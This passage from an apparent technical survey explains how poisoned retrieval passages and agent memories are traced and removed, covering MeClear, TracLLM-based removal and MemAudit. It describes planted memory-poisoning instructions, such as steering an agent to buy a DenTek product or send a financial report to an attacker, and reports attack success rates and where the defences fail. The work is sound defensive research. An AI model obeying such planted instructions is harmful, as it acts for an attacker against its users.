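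## How do scores become a decision about what to remove?

Scores rank the items by blame but don't determine how many to remove. In the running example, the grade rises only when F1 and F2 are both removed. Someone who removed only the worst item would see no improvement and wrongly conclude that the score was incorrect.

Statisticians face a similar problem when they look for the data points that most affect an estimate. *Finding Most Influential Sets* (Konrad and Kuschnig, 2026) gives an example with a line fitted to five points, where the aim is to find the three points whose removal changes the slope the most. A greedy method removes the most influential point at each step, so it starts with point A, which has the largest effect alone. But the best set of three doesn't include A, and the greedy method never puts A back. Trying every set soon becomes impractical, since checking every group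 of 10 points out of 100 would take about 200 days at one microsecond per set. The paper presents a fast exact method for regression slopes, but it relies on a formula for the effect of deleting any set of points, and no such formula exists for language models.

*Most Influential Subset Selection* (2024) examines an improvement that takes less computation: scoring the remaining points again after each removal. This can find the best pair in some cases where a single ranking fails because effects cancel. It would also help in the running example, where removing F1 changes the Shapley value of F2 from −1/6 to −1/2 because the harm is no longer divided between F2 and its copy. However, each removal requires a new set of model runs.

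### How MeClear chooses

Yang and colleagues score the items only once. MeClear then tests larger and larger removals:

1. Flag every item with a Shapley estimate below −τ, where τ is the tolerance (0.05 in the experiments).
2. Order the flagged items from most to least negative.
3. Run the model without the first item, then without the first two, and so on until all the flagged items are out.
4. Reject any removal that doesn't raise the grade or that fails a recovery check, such as two correct answers in two trials.
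5. Of the remaining removals, choose the one with the highest grade. If there is a tie, choose the smallest. If no removal passed, keep the full context.

With h flagged items, MeClear tests h of the 2ʰ − 1 possible removals. It continues even when a removal doesn't help, which is necessary when several items cause the same harm. In the case about John's trip, for example, the grade rose only when both paraphrases were removed.

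### What the guarantee covers

Yang and colleagues prove that the chosen context never has a lower measured grade than the full one. If MeClear removes anything, the chosen context has passed the recovery check, and no smaller removal that passed has the same grade. The measured grade can't fall because keeping the full context is always an option. This would be true even if the ranking were random, so the guarantee doesn't show that the scores are any good.

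The proof covers only the removals in this sequence. Suppose the context also contains a harmless item B, and sampling error places it between F1 and F2 in the ranking. The next table shows what happens if B is irrelevant and if the model needs both G and B to give the right date.

| Items removed | Grade if B is irrelevant | Grade if the model needs B |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| F1 | 0 | 0 |
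| F1, B | 0 | 0 |
| F1, B, F2 | 1 | 0 |
| F1, F2 (never tested) | 1 | 1 |

If B is irrelevant, MeClear removes one more item than necessary. If B is needed for a correct answer, every removal in the sequence fails, so MeClear keeps the full context and the wrong answer, although removing only F1 and F2 would have corrected the answer.

An unnecessary removal is easy to undo. After a successful removal, we could put the items back one at a time and leave in any that don't spoil the answer. If every removal in the sequence fails, we could test other combinations of the flagged items. This would usually take few runs in the *MeClear* cases, which contained 1.5 planted memories on average. MeClear also flagged 0.623 harmless memories per case, so a typical list had about two items and only three possible removals (either item alone or both).

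The exact-match rates given earlier (47.0% for MeClear and 54.2% for ProxySPEX) seem to describe the lists before the removal stage, so we can't tell from them how many harmless memories that stage would have kept. The removal stage also can't add items to the list, so a harmful item whose diluted score falls within the tolerance always stays in the context.

The guarantee also applies only to measured grades. If each grade can be off by up to η, the true grade can fall by as much as 2η even when the measured one doesn't fall. Testing several removals increases the risk of a false success. Suppose three removals each leave the model with a 50% chance of answering correctly. Each has a 25% chance of giving two correct answers in two trials, but there is a 58% chance that at least one of the three will. Checking the chosen removal again with new runs would be safer.

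### Removing a fixed number and repeating

Wang and colleagues remove the five texts TracLLM ranks highest, rather than every text above a cutoff score, and repeat the search until the output changes. This works well when several texts could each cause the harm alone, because an unchanged output leads to another round of removal.

In the test with ten planted instructions, the method removed 80% of the passages that contained any part of an instruction, and 93% of the passages it removed contained instruction text. The attack almost never succeeded afterwards, so most of the passages it missed probably held fragments of instructions that had been split between two passages.

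The next table shows the attack's success rate after one round with three planted texts per question. The last column shows how often the attacker's answer appeared without any planted text.

| Dataset | Before removal | After removing five texts | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 77% | 3% | 0% |
| NarrativeQA | 96% | 2% | 0% |
| QMSum | 88% | 0% | 0% |
| Natural Questions | 50% | 7% | 5% |
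| HotpotQA | 68% | 19% | 17% |
| MS MARCO | 39% | 16% | 9% |

On HotpotQA, the model gave the attacker's answer almost as often without an attack, so little of the remaining 19% reflects a failure. The gap between the two rates is largest on MS MARCO, at 7 points.

Removing five texts when only three are false passages always takes out at least two harmless ones. This matters little in a context of 50 passages, but removing five of seven memories would leave only two. In *MeClear*, the three lowest-scoring memories in each case included 93.6% of the planted ones, so always removing three would take out about 1.6 harmless memories per case, compared with 0.623 with the cutoff.

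All these removals apply only to texts the retriever has already returned. If the store contains more copies, the next search may return them. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes a system that retrieves again after each round and stops when it finds no more poisoned texts among the top K.

### Auditing a whole memory store

Tan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *MemAudit*, choose records to delete from an agent's memory after someone has noticed harmful behavior. They collect several harmful events, each with a query, the bad output and the records the agent had retrieved. For each record m in an event, they calculate

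influence of m = h(original output) − h(output without m)

where h is 1 for a harmful output and 0 for any other. This is a leave-one-out score, so two redundant records both get 0 for that event. Adding up the scores from many events should help, because a record hidden by its copy in one event may be the only copy retrieved in another.

MemAudit also gives each record a contradiction score. A small model estimates how strongly the record contradicts the most similar records in the store, giving more weight to those that are more similar. MemAudit then rescales the influence and contradiction scores and combines them into a final ranking, with a weight of 0.6 on influence and 0.4 on contradiction. It deletes the top-ranked records only after scoring all the events, because earlier deletions could change the scores in later events.

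Tan and colleagues tested MemAudit against MINJA, an attack that plants records through ordinary conversations with the agent. In the question-answering task, the planted records included instructions to shift multiple-choice answers whenever a question contained the word "food". In the shopping task, they led an agent looking for a toothbrush to buy a DenTek product. Planted records made up 20% of the store in the first task and 15% in the second. The table gives the attack's success rate before the audit and after deleting records based on each score.

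| Task and model | Before | Influence only | Contradiction only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, GPT-4o | 70% | 32% | 46% | 0% |
| Questions, GPT-4o-mini | 50% | 34% | 32% | 0% |
| Questions, DeepSeek | 70% | 28% | 49% | 10% |
| Shopping, GPT-4o | 83% | 48% | 47% | 0% |
| Shopping, GPT-4o-mini | 80% | 46% | 45% | 0% |
| Shopping, DeepSeek | 80% | 46% | 50% | 0% |

Deleting the same number of records at random made almost no difference. The leave-one-out part alone roughly halved the attack's success rate in most tests, so it found some of the planted records but left enough for the attack to continue.

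The combined results depend heavily on the weight. With 0.4 or 0.8 on influence instead of 0.6, the attack still succeeded 19 to 40% of the time. The default weight gave the best result in all six rows of the same tests, so it may suit these two attacks better than it would suit a new one. (For DeepSeek on the questions, another table in the paper gives 0% instead of 10% for what appears to be the same setting.)

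MemAudit stopped working when planted records made up about a quarter of the store. After deletion, the attack still succeeded 40 to 70% of the time on the questions and 80 to 87% in the shopping task. Tan and colleagues explain that when many planted records support one another, deleting one has little effect while others remain, and their agreement also lowers their contradiction scores. In the shopping task, the program also searched the store again after each test deletion, so another planted record could take the deleted one's place. When this much of the store is planted, Tan and colleagues suggest restoring an earlier version of the memory or cleaning the whole store.

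### Hiding an item or deleting it

MeClear hides the chosen memories for one query but never deletes anything from storage, because a record that spoils one answer, such as the article about the previous president, may be necessary for another. The drawback is that a planted record stays in the store, and the system has to find it again each time a query retrieves it.

A score from one query is weak evidence for permanently deleting a record, and it can't establish that the record is safe. One record that Gao and colleagues tested contains an instruction to send a copy of the end-of-month financial report to an attacker's address, and it has no effect on other requests. To detect such records, they compare a record's leave-one-out influence on an ordinary query with its influence on a query that triggers it, and look for a large increase. This works only if the tester already suspects what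 the trigger is.

*Forgetting is Not Always Bad* proposes something between hiding and deletion, in which the agent gradually weakens a suspicious memory. *memorywire* (2026), a proposed common format for memory operations, reports recovery tests on a store with 30 planted entries. The score for each recovery procedure is

HarmonicMean(share of planted entries removed, share of useful memory kept) × resistance to the planted entries coming back

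Doing nothing and wiping the store both score 0, because the harmonic mean is 0 if either share is 0. The hardest entries had a harmful instruction inside an otherwise true and useful memory. No automatic procedure removed any of these entries unless the procedure was destructive, so memorywire sets them aside for a person to review. Splitting such a memory into sentences and scoring each one might let the reviewer delete only the instruction.

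Deletion can also leave the information behind. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) warns that deleted content can survive in summaries, search indexes and copies. *MemCut* (2026) measured this with 456 facts in three kinds of memory system. Deleting the records that disclosed a fact reduced the share of questions the assistant answered about it by 12 to 50 points. But a model given the surviving related records could still recover the fact 85 to 99% of the time. Deleting up to ten records found by search lowered this to between 48 and 86%. The test concerned private facts, but a false claim could survive in the same way. After deleting a harmful record, one should therefore also look for summaries the agent wrote from it.

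### Checking a repair without knowing the answer

MeClear needs the right answer, or a judge that can recognize it, both to score the items and to test its removals. Developers have the right answers to their test questions, but the system usually doesn't have the right answer when a user asks a new question.

Tracing a bad output requires only that someone has flagged it. Wang and colleagues suggest that the flag could come from a user, a fact-checking system, an attack detector or a developer. Tan and colleagues also start from harmful outputs, but these were easy to recognize in their tests because they computed the harm score by checking for the attack's trigger and its intended result, such as a completed purchase of the DenTek product. An investigator who didn't know the attacker's goal would need a more general way to recognize harm.

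A flagged output is enough to find the likely cause, but not to confirm the repair. In the running example, removing all three items prevents the wrong date, but the model then gives no date. Removing only F1 and F2 gives the right one. The probability of the wrong date is 0 in both cases, so we can't use it to choose between them. Choosing the smaller removal helps here, but in another context it could leave a different false claim. Someone still has to check the new answer against a trusted source. This adds only one answer to check, whereas MeClear had to grade about 64 coalitions for a context of seven memories.
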